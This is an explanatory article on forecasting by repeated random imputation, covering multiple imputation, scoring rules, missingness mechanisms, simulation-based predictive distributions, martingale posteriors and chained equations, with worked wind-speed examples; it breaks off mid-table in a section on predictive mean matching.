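# Forecasting by repeated random imputation: approximating a predictive distribution and averaging the draws

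## Forecasting as the filling-in of a missing value

In statistics, imputation means filling in an unknown value in a data set. Forecasters can borrow imputation methods because the future value they want to predict is also unknown. Forecasting by repeated random imputation treats that value as an empty cell in a table and fills it many times, each time with a random draw from the distribution that the known data make plausible. Together, the draws approximate the range of what might happen, and forecasters often report the average of the draws as their single best estimate.

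Suppose a sensor has recorded average wind speeds of 12, 15, 14, 18 and 17 km/h from Monday to Friday. The table below lists each day's reading with the two before it.

| Day | Two days before | One day before | That day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| Thursday | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| Friday | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Saturday | 18 | 17 | |

On Friday evening nobody can look up the last cell, but we can use the complete rows to work out how a day's reading tends to depend on the two before it, then apply that relation to 18 and 17. Three rows are far too few for this; a real table would have hundreds or thousands. If Saturday had already passed and the sensor had lost the reading, the table and the calculation would be exactly the same.

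Golyandina and Osipov (2006), in *The "Caterpillar"-SSA method for analysis of time series with missing values*, put the point in general terms: when the missing values lie at the end of a series, filling them in is the same problem as forecasting. Their technique, singular spectrum analysis, cuts a series into overlapping windows of equal length and finds a pattern that the windows share (formally, a low-dimensional space that contains them all). It then solves for the missing entries that would keep a window inside that space. If only the last entry $x_n$ is missing, the solution is a weighted sum of the earlier ones,

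$$x_n = a_1 x_{n-1} + a_2 x_{n-2} + \dots + a_{n-1} x_1,$$

which any forecaster would recognise as a linear forecasting rule.

Forecasts can also be used to fill in missing values. Rodrigues and de Carvalho, in *Spectral modeling of time series with missing data*, fill gaps with a weighted combination of forecasts and "hindcasts", which are forecasts run backwards in time. Forecasting fills a gap at the end of a series, where there is no later data to hindcast from, so a method's success on interior gaps is only weak evidence that it will forecast well.

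*Wind energy forecasting with missing values within a fully conditional specification framework* (Wen, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that forecasts wind farm output from a table of this kind. Each row holds recent power readings followed by the later reading to be forecast. Any cell may be empty in the training rows, and the last cell is always empty in the forecasting rows. One joint model of all the columns fills in the missing inputs and the future value together, which Wen and colleagues call universal imputation. The more common practice, impute-then-predict, is to fill in the inputs first and then run a separate forecasting model on them.

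Either way, the last row has to resemble the earlier ones, and treating the future as a missing value does not guarantee that it will. Wen and colleagues assume that it does by taking the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

### One best guess or many draws

Take a model that predicts 16 km/h for Saturday. Deterministic imputation writes 16 in the cell. Stochastic imputation writes 16 plus a random error from a distribution as wide as the model's usual misses, so the cell might receive 13 or 19 instead. The statistician Stef van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, labels the two methods "predict" and "draw":

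$$\text{predict: } \dot y = \hat y \qquad\qquad \text{draw: } \dot y = \hat y + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted value and $\varepsilon$ the random error. There are cruder deterministic rules too. One of them copies the last observation into the gap, which would give 17 for Saturday. Forecasters know that rule as the naive forecast.

*Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of van Buuren's textbook on missing data, shows why it can help to add noise to a good guess, using daily ozone readings from 1973, about a quarter of which are missing. When van Buuren fills the gaps with predictions from solar radiation, the fills all lie on one straight line. They vary less than real ozone levels do, and the correlation between ozone and radiation rises from 0.35 to 0.39. Each fill may be the best guess for its own day, but the real readings are very unlikely to have lined up like that. Adding random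 errors to the predictions restores the scatter. It also exposes the model's faults, since one of the random fills came out negative, which is impossible for an ozone level.

Multiple imputation repeats the random fill $L$ times. With $L = 4$, the draws for Saturday might be 17, 13, 19 and 15. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the missing value remains given the data. *Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, from the same textbook, plots several fills for each missing ozone day. The fills for days 25 to 27, which were cold and windy, are close together because low ozone is nearly certain in such weather.

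The draws stand in for the predictive distribution, which is the probability distribution of the future value given everything observed, $p(y_{T+1} \mid y_1, \dots, y_T)$. A point forecast is a single number reported as the forecast. Wen and colleagues use the mean of the draws,

$$\hat y_{T+1} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \tilde y_i,$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the $i$-th draw. For the four draws above it is 16, the number that deterministic imputation wrote into the cell at once and at less cost. Someone who wants only that number has gained nothing here from the draws. Someone who needs to know whether 20 km/h is a serious possibility has gained a good deal, at least once there are more than four of them.

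A plug-in forecast replaces an unknown quantity with one best guess and then treats the guess as known. The unknown is usually a model parameter. Snyder, Ord and Koehler, in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, use the term for the method that sets the parameters to their maximum likelihood estimates, the values under which the observed data are most probable. The unknown can also be a missing input. If Friday's sensor reading were missing, a forecaster might enter 17 and treat it as a real measurement. A plug-in forecast can still include many possible outcomes, for example by drawing Saturday's random error a thousand times, but the draws will be spread too narrowly because they leave out uncertainty about the guess.

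### How to score a forecast

The root mean squared error (RMSE) applies to point forecasts. Square each miss, average the squares and take the root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t - \hat y_t)^2}.$$

Two forecasts that miss by 1 and 7 km/h have squared errors of 1 and 49, which average 25, so the RMSE is 5 km/h. This is higher than the average miss of 4 km/h because squaring gives the larger miss extra weight.

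To score a whole distribution, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For $L$ draws and an outcome $y$ it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}|\tilde y_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2L^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}|\tilde y_i - \tilde y_j|,$$

and lower is better. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between the draws themselves, a credit for spread. Say Saturday comes in at 18. The draws 17, 13, 19 and 15 miss by 1, 5, 1 and 3, an average of 2.5. The average distance between two draws (counting each draw's zero distance to itself) also happens to be 2.5, and half of that is 1.25. The CRPS is therefore 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. A forecaster who had staked everything on 16 has no spread to subtract and scores 2. Had Saturday come in at exactly 16, the draws would have scored 0.75 and the single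 number a perfect 0, so the score does reward confidence when the confidence turns out to be right.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated prediction intervals. If a forecaster issues 95% intervals for 200 days and the outcome falls inside on 170 of them, coverage is 85% and the intervals are too narrow. Coverage has to be judged together with the width of the intervals, because a forecaster can raise it just by widening them. An interval from 0 to 500 km/h, for example, covers almost any wind speed.

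### Why the cell is empty

Known readings are a safe guide to a missing one only if the reason it is missing does not bias the estimate. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the usual classification of these reasons in 1976, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, also from van Buuren's textbook, explains it in plain terms.

Values are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of going missing. For example, when a sensor's battery goes flat, a reading from a calm day is as likely to be lost as one from a stormy day.

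Values are missing at random, a weaker condition with a confusingly similar name, if the chance of going missing may depend on the observed data but does not depend on the missing value once those data are taken into account. R4DS's *Missing data mechanisms*, a set of study notes, has the example of a temperature sensor that a maintenance crew switches off, and the crew never works weekends. The gaps then depend on the day of the week, which the table records. In symbols, with $R$ marking which cells are observed,

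$$P(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = P(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}).$$

Under this condition, as Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, points out, the imputer does not need an explicit model of why values go missing.

Values are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, if a wind sensor cuts out above 20 km/h, it records only speeds up to 20, so fills modelled on its readings will be too low. Nobody could detect this error from the table alone.

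Saturday's wind speed is missing from the table on Friday evening because of its date, not because of how hard the wind will blow. Since the table records the date, the value is missing at random in Rubin's sense. Future values do not quite fit the stricter class, missing completely at random, in which the textbook puts the people left out of a simple random survey. Those people come from all over the population, whereas future values all come from one end of the series. If the wind strengthens from month to month, the missing values will tend to be larger than the recorded ones, but a model with a trend in it can allow for this. In a stationary series, the date carries no information about the size of a value, so the distinction between the two classes disappears.

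Past inputs come with no such guarantee. Wen and colleagues mention sensors that fail when power output falls below a threshold, and communication links that drop when the wind comes from a particular direction. They class both as missing not at random and leave such cases to future work. Their own "missing at random" requires gaps to be independent of the values altogether, which is nearer to Rubin's "completely at random". It still allows long gaps, because it restricts only the cause of a gap. By Rubin's definition, the wind-direction case would be manageable if the table records the direction, but the threshold case would not. A single row can contain both future and past gaps, such as an empty cell for Saturday, which has not happened yet, and another for Friday, when a gale knocked out the sensor.

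### Where the idea came from

Statisticians first filled in each missing value with a single guess. *Historic overview*, also from the textbook, traces the first formulas for replacing a missing observation to Allan and Wishart in 1930, and the word "imputation" in this sense to US Census Bureau work of 1957. Rubin objected that a single guess makes results look more certain than they are, because standard calculations treat the guess as a measurement. In the early 1970s, at the Educational Testing Service in Princeton, he proposed imputing each missing value several times. A 1977 report developed the idea for missing incomes in the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey, and suggested that about five imputations would be enough.

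Many scientists were cool to the idea and wondered why they would want anything other than the best guess, according to Quanta Magazine's *When Data Is Missing, Scientists Guess. Then Guess Again* (2024). Storing several copies of a census on punch cards was also almost impossible. Rubin's 1987 book on survey nonresponse supplied the theory and the rules for combining results.

Forecasters came to random draws by a different route. Bayesian economists already treated past and future values as parts of one joint distribution, with only the past values observed; Doan, Litterman and Sims describe their forecasting method this way. But computing the predictive distribution several steps ahead requires a multiple integral, which Shu-Ing Liu describes as very difficult to evaluate, especially at longer horizons. Thompson and Miller (1986), in *Sampling the Future*, avoided the integral by simulation.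 Their method draws plausible parameter values, draws the next observation, uses it to draw the one after, and repeats the process many times.

A year later Martin Tanner and Wing Hung Wong published data augmentation, an algorithm that alternates between drawing the missing data given the model's parameters and drawing the parameters given the completed data. The missing data can include a future value. In a 2007 journal paper, Golyandina and Osipov stated explicitly that forecasting a time series is equivalent to filling in missing values, although their method fills them in deterministically. Wen and colleagues cite them for this equivalence, but fill the empty last column $L$ times with random draws, using a chained-equations algorithm that fills one column at a time.

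### Rubin's purpose and the forecaster's

In *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, Rubin (1996) gives the objective as "valid frequency inference" for people who analyse public databases that someone else compiled. Such a user wants to estimate a property of the population, perhaps its average income. *Why and when multiple imputation works* requires the estimate to be right on average and its confidence intervals to contain the true value at least as often as their stated level. The individual imputed values are only a means to that inference and are not meant as guesses of any one person's income.

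In the textbook's simulation, deterministic fills are better guesses of the missing values than stochastic fills, but they give a worse estimate of a regression coefficient. *Imputation is not prediction* reports an RMSE of 0.725 for deterministic fills and 1.025 for stochastic ones over 1,000 artificial data sets. In the same setting, *How to evaluate imputation methods* estimates the coefficient, whose true value is 1. Stochastic fills give 0.995, while deterministic fills give 1.343 on average, with a typical 95% interval from 1.065 to 1.62 that excludes the true value.

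Van Buuren concludes that RMSE should not be used to choose an imputation method, and for Rubin's purpose that seems right. But RMSE is a fair test of a point forecast, because the outcome will be observed and the error matters to whoever relied on the forecast. The missing incomes of the 1970s were never available to compare with their imputed values, whereas Saturday's wind speed will be, and an electricity trader who relied on the forecast will pay for the error. Coverage also means something different in forecasting. A forecaster's interval has to contain the next outcome, which would still vary if the population were known perfectly, while Rubin's intervals have to contain a fixed property of the population and shrink towards zero width as data accumulate.

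A good draw has to meet the same standard for both purposes. Murray likens multiple imputation to building a predictive interval from a regression, which must account for both the randomness of the unseen value and uncertainty about the regression itself. A forecaster can adopt this standard from Rubin unchanged. Five imputations may be plenty for averaging a survey estimate, but they are too few to estimate where the outer 2.5% of a predictive distribution begins.

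## How repeated draws average over what is unknown

Suppose that tomorrow's wind speed $Y$ depends on today's reading $X$ through the rule

$$Y = 10 + 0.8\,(X - 10) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 4. Under this rule wind speeds tend back towards 10 km/h, so a reading of 15 today makes 14 the best guess for tomorrow. Today, however, the sensor failed. Going by the earlier readings, the forecaster can say only that $X$ is normally distributed with mean 12 and variance 9.

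If $X$ is 12, then $Y$ has mean 11.6 and variance 4. If $X$ is 15, the mean is 14 and the variance is still 4. The forecaster does not know the value of $X$, so the predictive distribution must average the distributions of $Y$ over every possible value of $X$, weighting each by the probability of that value. Averaging over an unknown quantity in this way is called marginalisation, and the result no longer depends on that quantity.

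### From an integral to a table of draws

Write $u$ for the unknown quantities and $D$ for everything observed. The predictive density is

$$p(y \mid D) = \int p(y, u \mid D)\,du = \int p(y \mid u, D)\,p(u \mid D)\,du.$$

The first integral adds up the joint density of $y$ and $u$ over every possible $u$. The second splits that joint density into two parts that a forecaster can usually work with, which here are the rule for $Y$ given $X$ and the distribution of $X$ given the past.

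The wind example has an exact answer. The rule is the same as

$$Y = 11.6 + 0.8\,(X - 12) + \varepsilon.$$

The last two terms average zero, so the predictive mean is 11.6. They are independent, so their variances add to give 0.64 × 9 + 4 = 9.76. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so the 95% interval runs from 5.5 to 17.7 km/h.

A plug-in forecaster who enters 12 for $X$ gets the same mean but a variance of only 4. The resulting 95% interval, from 7.7 to 15.5, contains the outcome about 79% of the time. The means agree because the rule is a straight line. With a curved rule, plugging in a single value could shift the mean too.

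Most forecasting models have no exact answer of this kind, but a forecaster can still draw from them. Draw a value of $X$ from its distribution, put it into the rule and add a random error. Then discard $X$ and keep the result. Six rounds might go like this:

| Draw | $X$ | $10 + 0.8(X - 10)$ | Noise | $Y$ (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.16 | +1.8 | 11.96 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 14.72 | −0.7 | 14.02 |
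| 3 | 12.7 | 12.16 | +2.4 | 14.56 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.92 | −1.5 | 6.42 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 12.88 | −3.1 | 9.78 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 10.88 | +0.6 | 11.48 |

The kept values average 11.37, close to 11.6. A value at or below the fourth, 6.42, has a probability of about 5% under the exact distribution and about 0.5% under the plug-in one, because such low values usually come from a low $X$.

Discarding $X$ performs the integral. Each round produces a pair $(X, Y)$ from the joint distribution, and ignoring one member of the pair does not change how often the other takes a given value. For any threshold $c$,

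$$P(\tilde y_i \le c) = \int P(Y \le c \mid u, D)\,p(u \mid D)\,du = P(Y \le c \mid D).$$

If the draws are independent, the law of large numbers does the rest. As $L$ grows, the share of draws at or below $c$ converges to the probability that the future value is at or below $c$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{\tilde y_i \le c\} \;\longrightarrow\; P(Y \le c \mid D).$$

The same is true of the mean of the draws, provided the predictive distribution has a mean. How large $L$ has to be depends on the feature of the distribution that the forecaster wants to estimate.

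Wen and colleagues use this shortcut when they keep only the last entry of each imputed row, and they describe it as a surrogate for the integral that works when $L$ is quite large. Even a single draw comes from the right distribution, but $L$ must be large for the collection of draws to resemble that distribution.

### Averaging too early

The forecaster has to apply the rule to each draw of $X$ and then average the results. A forecaster who averages many draws first will enter a value very close to 12 into the rule and get the plug-in forecast again.

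Stopping at the table's third column is also a mistake, because those values vary with $X$ but leave out the noise. Their variance is only 5.76, so a 95% interval based on them covers about 87% of outcomes. The third column is fine for estimating the mean alone, and its estimate is slightly steadier than the last column's.

Medical statisticians who predict deaths from incomplete patient records must also choose where to average. Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede (2018), in *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome*, write the predictive density as an integral over the missing inputs and the regression coefficients, and compare two ways of approximating it. One method fits a model to each completed data set, predicts a probability from each model and averages the probabilities. The other averages the models' coefficients and predicts from the resulting single model.

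Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds can give different answers. Suppose two completed data sets imply log-odds of 0 and 4 for the same patient. The corresponding probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%, but the average log-odds of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Only averaging the probabilities approximates the integral. With a yes-or-no outcome, the averaged probability fully specifies the predictive distribution, so there is no need to draw the outcome. On records of 1,053 heart patients and 694 leukaemia patients, Mertens and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the methods, but the predicted probabilities varied substantially less when they averaged probabilities.

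### Which unknowns the draws cover

Suppose the forecaster draws $X$ once, gets 15.9, and then adds a million different random errors to the forecast based on that value. The draws will converge to a distribution with mean 14.72 and variance 4, which omits the uncertainty about $X$. Another million draws would not help, because $X$ is the same in all of them. Draws average over an unknown quantity only if the forecaster redraws it every time, so readers of a simulated forecast should check which quantities changed between draws.

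The example above has a missing input, and a forecast further ahead also has unknown intermediate values. To forecast the speed for the day after tomorrow, the forecaster puts each draw of tomorrow's speed back into the rule as the new $X$, as Thompson and Miller did to build their simulated futures. The exact mean is then 11.28 and the variance is 0.64 × 9.76 + 4 = 10.25. A forecaster who instead enters 11.6 for tomorrow and draws only the final error again gets a variance of 4 and about 78% coverage.

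Hidden states are quantities that no sensor records directly, such as the true wind speed behind a noisy reading. If today's sensor had worked but its reading still left the true speed uncertain, with a mean of 12 and a variance of 9, the calculation for tomorrow would be the same. Some hidden states have no physical meaning. For example, Wen, Pinson and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Missing Values in Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting*, use a neural network that turns a set of unobserved random numbers into a complete row of wind power values, with a new set for each draw.

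Model parameters are unknown too. Take a simpler case, in which $n$ past readings are independent with an unknown mean $\mu$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$. If the forecaster has no other information about $\mu$, its distribution given the data is normal, centred on the sample average $\bar y$, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Each draw takes a new $\mu$ from this distribution and then a new reading around that $\mu$. The variances add up as before:

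$$\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid D) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With 10 readings, the plug-in forecast that fixes $\mu$ at $\bar y$ understates the variance enough to cut the coverage of a 95% interval to about 93.8%. With 100 readings, coverage is 94.9%, so the shortfall is barely noticeable. This loss is much smaller than the one from the missing sensor reading, but it grows with the number of parameters. In a linear regression with $k$ coefficients, the $1/n$ becomes $k/n$ when averaged over the training rows, so 20 coefficients estimated from 100 rows add about 20% to the variance.

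Wen and colleagues hold the parameters fixed at the forecasting stage, so their draws cover the missing inputs and the noise but not uncertainty about the parameters. They remark that small data sets are rare in wind forecasting, and with a long record the omission probably has little effect on an ordinary day. I guess it matters more in unusual weather, when few past rows resemble the present one.

 

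The probability-averaging method of Mertens and colleagues refits the coefficients to each completed data set, so they change with the imputations, but it does not draw them from their full distribution.

A forecaster can also be unsure which model is right. Someone who gives the wind rule a 70% probability and a rival rule 30% would choose between them at random with those probabilities before each draw. The draws then reflect uncertainty about which of the two rules is right, but increasing $L$ will not make them account for a third rule that nobody thought of.

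### What "equally likely" means

Wen and colleagues call their draws "equally likely imputations", meaning that each draw carries the same weight, $1/L$, when the forecaster computes a mean, a probability or a quantile. Some wind speeds are still more probable than others; in the wind example, a draw is about seven times as likely to land near 11.6 as near 17.8, which is two standard deviations higher. More probable values have more influence because they are drawn more often, and every occurrence counts.

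The draws get equal weight because more plausible values are already drawn more often. Weighting each draw in the wind example by its own predictive density would count its plausibility twice, halving the variance from 9.76 to 4.88 and reducing the coverage of a 95% interval to about 83%.

Unequal weights are right when the draws come from the wrong distribution and the forecaster knows how to correct for it. Importance sampling does this by giving each draw a weight proportional to its density under the distribution the forecaster wants, divided by its density under the distribution that produced it.

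Suppose a program can only draw $X$ uniformly between 0 and 24, and it draws 6, 9, 12 and 15. The uniform density is the same for all four, so their weights are proportional to the normal density with mean 12 and variance 9. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.06, 0.26, 0.43 and 0.26 (rounded). The program then draws a $Y$ for each $X$ and gives it the same weight as that $X$.

To get back to equal weights, the forecaster resamples, picking from the weighted draws at random, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. The $Y$ that came from $X = 12$ will make up about 43% of the new collection and the one from $X = 6$ about 6%. Resampling adds no information. A thousand picks from these four draws still contain at most four different values, and if one draw had nearly all the weight, the new collection would consist almost entirely of copies of it. Weights also cannot supply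 values that the program never draws, such as an $X$ above 24.

The 2024 wind power model relies on this correction. To make a forecast, it needs hidden random numbers $u$ that fit the observed part of the row, $z^o$. A second neural network, the encoder, proposes $L$ sets of them from an approximate distribution $q$. Wen and colleagues give each proposal $u_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{r_1 + \dots + r_L}, \qquad r_i = \frac{p(z^o \mid u_i)\,p(u_i)}{q(u_i \mid z^o)}.$$

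The weight is high if $u_i$ explains the observed readings well and the encoder seldom proposes it. The method resamples $M$ of the $L$ completed rows with these weights and keeps only the future value from each. This corrects for errors in the encoder but not for errors in the fitted model $p$, because the weights come from that model.

### Deriving parameters from an imputed future

In the parameter example, the forecaster drew $\mu$ first and the future reading second. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, reverse this order. In their view, a parameter is uncertain only because some observations are missing, since anyone who had seen the whole population could calculate it. Draper and Guo (2023), in *Contribution to the discussion of "Martingale posterior distributions"*, point out that this idea was central to a 1922 paper by R. A. Fisher.

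Predictive resampling starts from a predictive distribution based on the $n$ real observations. It draws observation $n+1$ from this distribution, updates the distribution as if the draw were real data, draws observation $n+2$ from the updated version, and so on until the data set is very large. It then calculates the parameter from the real and imputed observations together. Repeating the whole run many times gives many values of the parameter, and their distribution is the martingale posterior.

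Fong and colleagues illustrate this with normal observations of variance 1, whose unknown mean has a normal prior distribution (the forecaster's belief before seeing data) with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior works like one extra observation of 0. After $N$ observations the estimate of the mean, $m_N$, is therefore their sum divided by $N+1$, and the next observation has predictive variance $1 + 1/(N+1)$. That observation moves the estimate by

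$$m_{N+1} - m_N = \frac{Y_{N+1} - m_N}{N+2},$$

and the variance of this move is

$$\frac{1}{(N+1)(N+2)} = \frac{1}{N+1} - \frac{1}{N+2}.$$

Adding up the variances of the moves from $N = n$ onwards leaves $1/(n+1)$, the variance that Bayes' rule gives for the unknown mean. The paper's example has 10 real observations, and each run imputes 1,000 more, which is enough to recover about 99% of this variance.

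Without the updating, every imputed observation would come from the same distribution, centred on the original estimate of 1.84. The long-run average would then be 1.84 in every run, and there would appear to be no uncertainty.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a general version of this equivalence in 1949. Fong and colleagues also start from other predictive rules, with no explicit prior. The simplest rule is to draw one of the past observations at random and put it back with a copy, which makes it more likely to be drawn again. Repeating this indefinitely reproduces the Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin published in 1981.

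Not every predictive rule will do. The sequence of updated distributions has to settle down to a limit, and on average that limit has to equal the distribution at the start:

$$E[P_\infty(y) \mid y_{1:n}] = P_n(y).$$

Here $P_n(y)$ is the predictive probability of a value at or below $y$ after $n$ observations, and $P_\infty(y)$ is its limit in a given run. Both conditions hold if, at every stage, all future observations have the same predictive distribution given the data so far. The predictive distribution is then a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next update equals its current value.

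Under the second condition, averaging over all the runs returns the predictive distribution the procedure began with, so the procedure does not improve a forecast of the next observation alone. Fong and colleagues say that they build predictive distributions to learn about parameters, not to forecast. A forecaster might still use the method to judge how well the data determine a long-run quantity, such as the share of days with wind above 20 km/h.

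The conditions also fit most time series badly. In the wind example, a known reading of 12 today gives a mean of 11.6 for tomorrow and 11.28 for the day after, so the future values have different distributions. Fong and colleagues work with independent observations and leave time series to later research. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists one extension to time series, by Moya and Walker in 2025.

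Other statisticians have loosened the martingale condition. Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, allow the distributions of the next observation and the one after it to differ, as long as the differences shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Several common methods meet this condition but not the strict one, including kernel estimators, which smooth past data into a density. *TabMGP* (2025) calls "martingale posterior" somewhat of a misnomer, since any predictive rule with a well-defined limit produces a posterior of this kind. The wind rule fails even Battiston and Cappello's looser condition. Given today's reading, the variance is 4 for tomorrow and 6.56 for the day after, and that gap does not shrink as the record grows.

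Rossell, in *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, notes that a method without an explicit prior still has an implied one, which can be found by dividing the posterior by the likelihood and which depends on the data. In an example with 100 yes-or-no observations and a true probability of 0.5, the implied prior puts little weight near 0.5. Rossell also doubts that the method reduces computing time, because each imputed data set may need its own optimisation. Fong and colleagues report a large speedup in one application, where drawing 1,000 posterior samples of a two-variable density took about 10 seconds, against 4 minutes for a conventional Bayesian model. But they had chosen that application's update rule for its speed, so the speedup may not extend to other predictive models.

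With some rules, the answer also depends on the order in which the observations enter, even when that order means nothing. Catalano, Fasano and Rebaudo, in *Contributed Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, warn that this can matter in small samples, although the effect fades as the data accumulate. Fong and colleagues suggest averaging the predictive distribution over perhaps ten random orderings.

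A wrong predictive model is a more serious problem. The spread of the runs depends on the model's noise level, so a model that understates the noise will understate the uncertainty about the parameter. In a regression example by Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, ranges that should have contained the true coefficient 95% of the time did so only 78.5% of the time. They address this by starting each run from a different bootstrap resample, a data set of the original size drawn with replacement from the real observations. The starting points then vary roughly as much as fresh samples would, regardless of the model's noise level. This needs no extra simulation, and the resulting ranges tend to be too wide rather than too narrow. Resampling does not remove the bias of a model whose parameter estimate would be wrong even with unlimited data.

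## How the imputations are generated and checked

In the wind example, the forecaster knew both the rule linking one day's wind to the next and the distribution of the missing reading. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate both from a table that also has missing values.

### What a draw has to include

*How to generate multiple imputations*, from van Buuren's textbook, builds up a draw in stages. Its data come from a Mr Whiteside, who recorded the weekly gas consumption of his house in south-east England and the outside temperature. Suppose the gas figure is missing for a week when the temperature was 5 °C. The regression line is

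$$y = 5.49 - 0.29x,$$

with gas in thousands of cubic feet, so the prediction is 4.04. A forecaster who repeats this a thousand times gets 4.04 a thousand times.

The next method adds a normal error to the line's prediction of 4.04 for each draw. The error has a standard deviation of 0.86, which matches the scatter of the weeks around the line, so 95% of the draws fall between about 2.4 and 5.7. This is still a plug-in forecast, because it treats the line as exactly known. The third method therefore draws a new line before each imputation and then adds the noise. The new line can come from a Bayesian posterior distribution or from refitting the regression to a bootstrap resample of the weeks.

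With one input, drawing the line as well as the noise gives a variance of roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1 + k^2}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of weeks and $k$ is the distance of the input from its average, in standard deviations. Whiteside recorded 56 weeks, and 5 °C is close to the average, so the uncertain line adds only about 2% to the variance. In a week three standard deviations colder than average, it would add about 18%. Fixed parameters therefore do most of their harm in unusual weather.

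Draws also have to reflect what the forecaster knows. Whiteside's house was insulated partway through the record and used less gas afterward. If the missing week came after the insulation, draws based on temperature alone will be too high on average and too spread out. Their 95% intervals might still cover 95% of all weeks, insulated or not, but the forecaster knows that this 5 °C week was an insulated one. Adding insulation to the regression lowers the draws and reduces their spread.

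Rubin calls imputations that support valid inference "proper". Murray explains that Rubin later reduced the definition to three conditions, which concern what would happen if the same complete data lost different values each time. First, the average estimate over many imputations should match the complete-data estimate, apart from chance. Second, the average reported sampling variance should match its complete-data counterpart. Third, the estimates should vary between imputations as much as their average would vary if different values had gone missing. Imputations made with the parameters fixed at their maximum likelihood values usually fail this third condition.

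Imputations can be proper for one purpose and improper for another. For example, a normal model of skewed data may work well for estimating the mean but badly for an extreme quantile. Murray adds that a rough model can still be good enough when few values are missing, because the observed values dominate the estimate. This does not help forecasters, because the only value they want to estimate is missing, so any error in the shape of its imputed distribution becomes an error in the forecast.

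### Filling the table one column at a time

When several columns have gaps, the imputer needs a joint distribution of all of them. Fully conditional specification, also called chained equations, avoids writing one down. Each column gets its own model, which predicts it from all the other columns. This is circular, since the model for one column needs the gaps in the others to be filled already, so Wen and colleagues start with crude fills and improve them in rounds:

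1. Put 0 in every gap of the training table.
2. Take the first column and fit a model that predicts it from the others, using only the rows where it was really observed. (Wen and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.)
3. Replace the fills in that column with new random draws based on the model, and leave the observed values alone.
4. Move to the next column, using the new fills in the first, and carry on to the last column, which holds the value to be forecast.
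5. Return to the first column and repeat. In their simulations, Wen and colleagues train for ten rounds.

The models are not refitted after this point. When a new row arrives, its last cell is empty and some of its inputs may be too. The models fill the gaps by the same rotation, and the value imputed for the last cell is kept. Repeating this $L$ times gives $L$ draws.

A row with three columns is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the columns are Thursday, Friday and Saturday, and that training has recovered the earlier wind rule exactly. Saturday's model is then

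$$\text{Sat} = 10 + 0.8\,(\text{Fri} - 10) + \text{noise},$$

with noise variance 4. Thursday drops out because it adds nothing once Friday is known. Friday has a neighbour on each side, and its model uses both:

$$\text{Fri} = 10 + 0.488\,(\text{Thu} - 10) + 0.488\,(\text{Sat} - 10) + \text{noise},$$

with noise variance 2.44. Thursday's reading was 15, Friday's sensor failed, and Saturday has not happened yet. One run might begin like this:

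| Round | Friday: model | Noise | Friday: fill | Saturday: model | Noise | Saturday: fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | | | 0 |
| 1 | 7.56 | +0.9 | 8.46 | 8.77 | −1.1 | 7.67 |
| 2 | 11.30 | +1.2 | 12.50 | 12.00 | +0.7 | 12.70 |
| 3 | 13.76 | −0.6 | 13.16 | 12.53 | +1.9 | 14.43 |
| 4 | 14.60 | +0.4 | 15.00 | 14.00 | −2.3 | 11.70 |

In round 1, the placeholder for Saturday lowers Friday's model value to 10 + 0.488 × 5 − 0.488 × 10 = 7.56. This effect shrinks quickly with more rounds. Over many runs, Saturday's imputed values would average 8.0 after one round, 11.2 after two and 13.1 after five, compared with an exact mean of 13.2.

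Using an invented value for Saturday to fill in Friday adds no new information, because the Saturday value was itself drawn from what Thursday and Friday imply. Friday's fills settle to a mean of 14 and a variance of 4, which is what Thursday's reading alone implies. Saturday's settle to a mean of 13.2 and a variance of 6.56.

If Friday's sensor had worked, the forecaster would have needed only one draw from Saturday's model and no rounds. With frozen models, the chain matters at the forecasting stage only when inputs are missing.

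### Borrowing an observed value

The noise in that table is normal, which is a poor fit for wind power because output cannot fall below zero or exceed the farm's capacity. Predictive mean matching avoids the need to choose a noise distribution. It uses the model only to find similar past cases, called donors, and then copies one donor's outcome.

Suppose the model predicts 16.0 km/h for Saturday. These are the five training rows with the closest predictions:

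| Donor | Predicted | Observed | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.7 | 13.1 | −2.6 |
| B | 15.9 | 18.4 | +2.5 |
| C | 16.0 | 15.2 | −0.8 |
| D | 16.2 | 19.6 | +3.4 |
| E | 16.4 | 14.7 | −1.7 |

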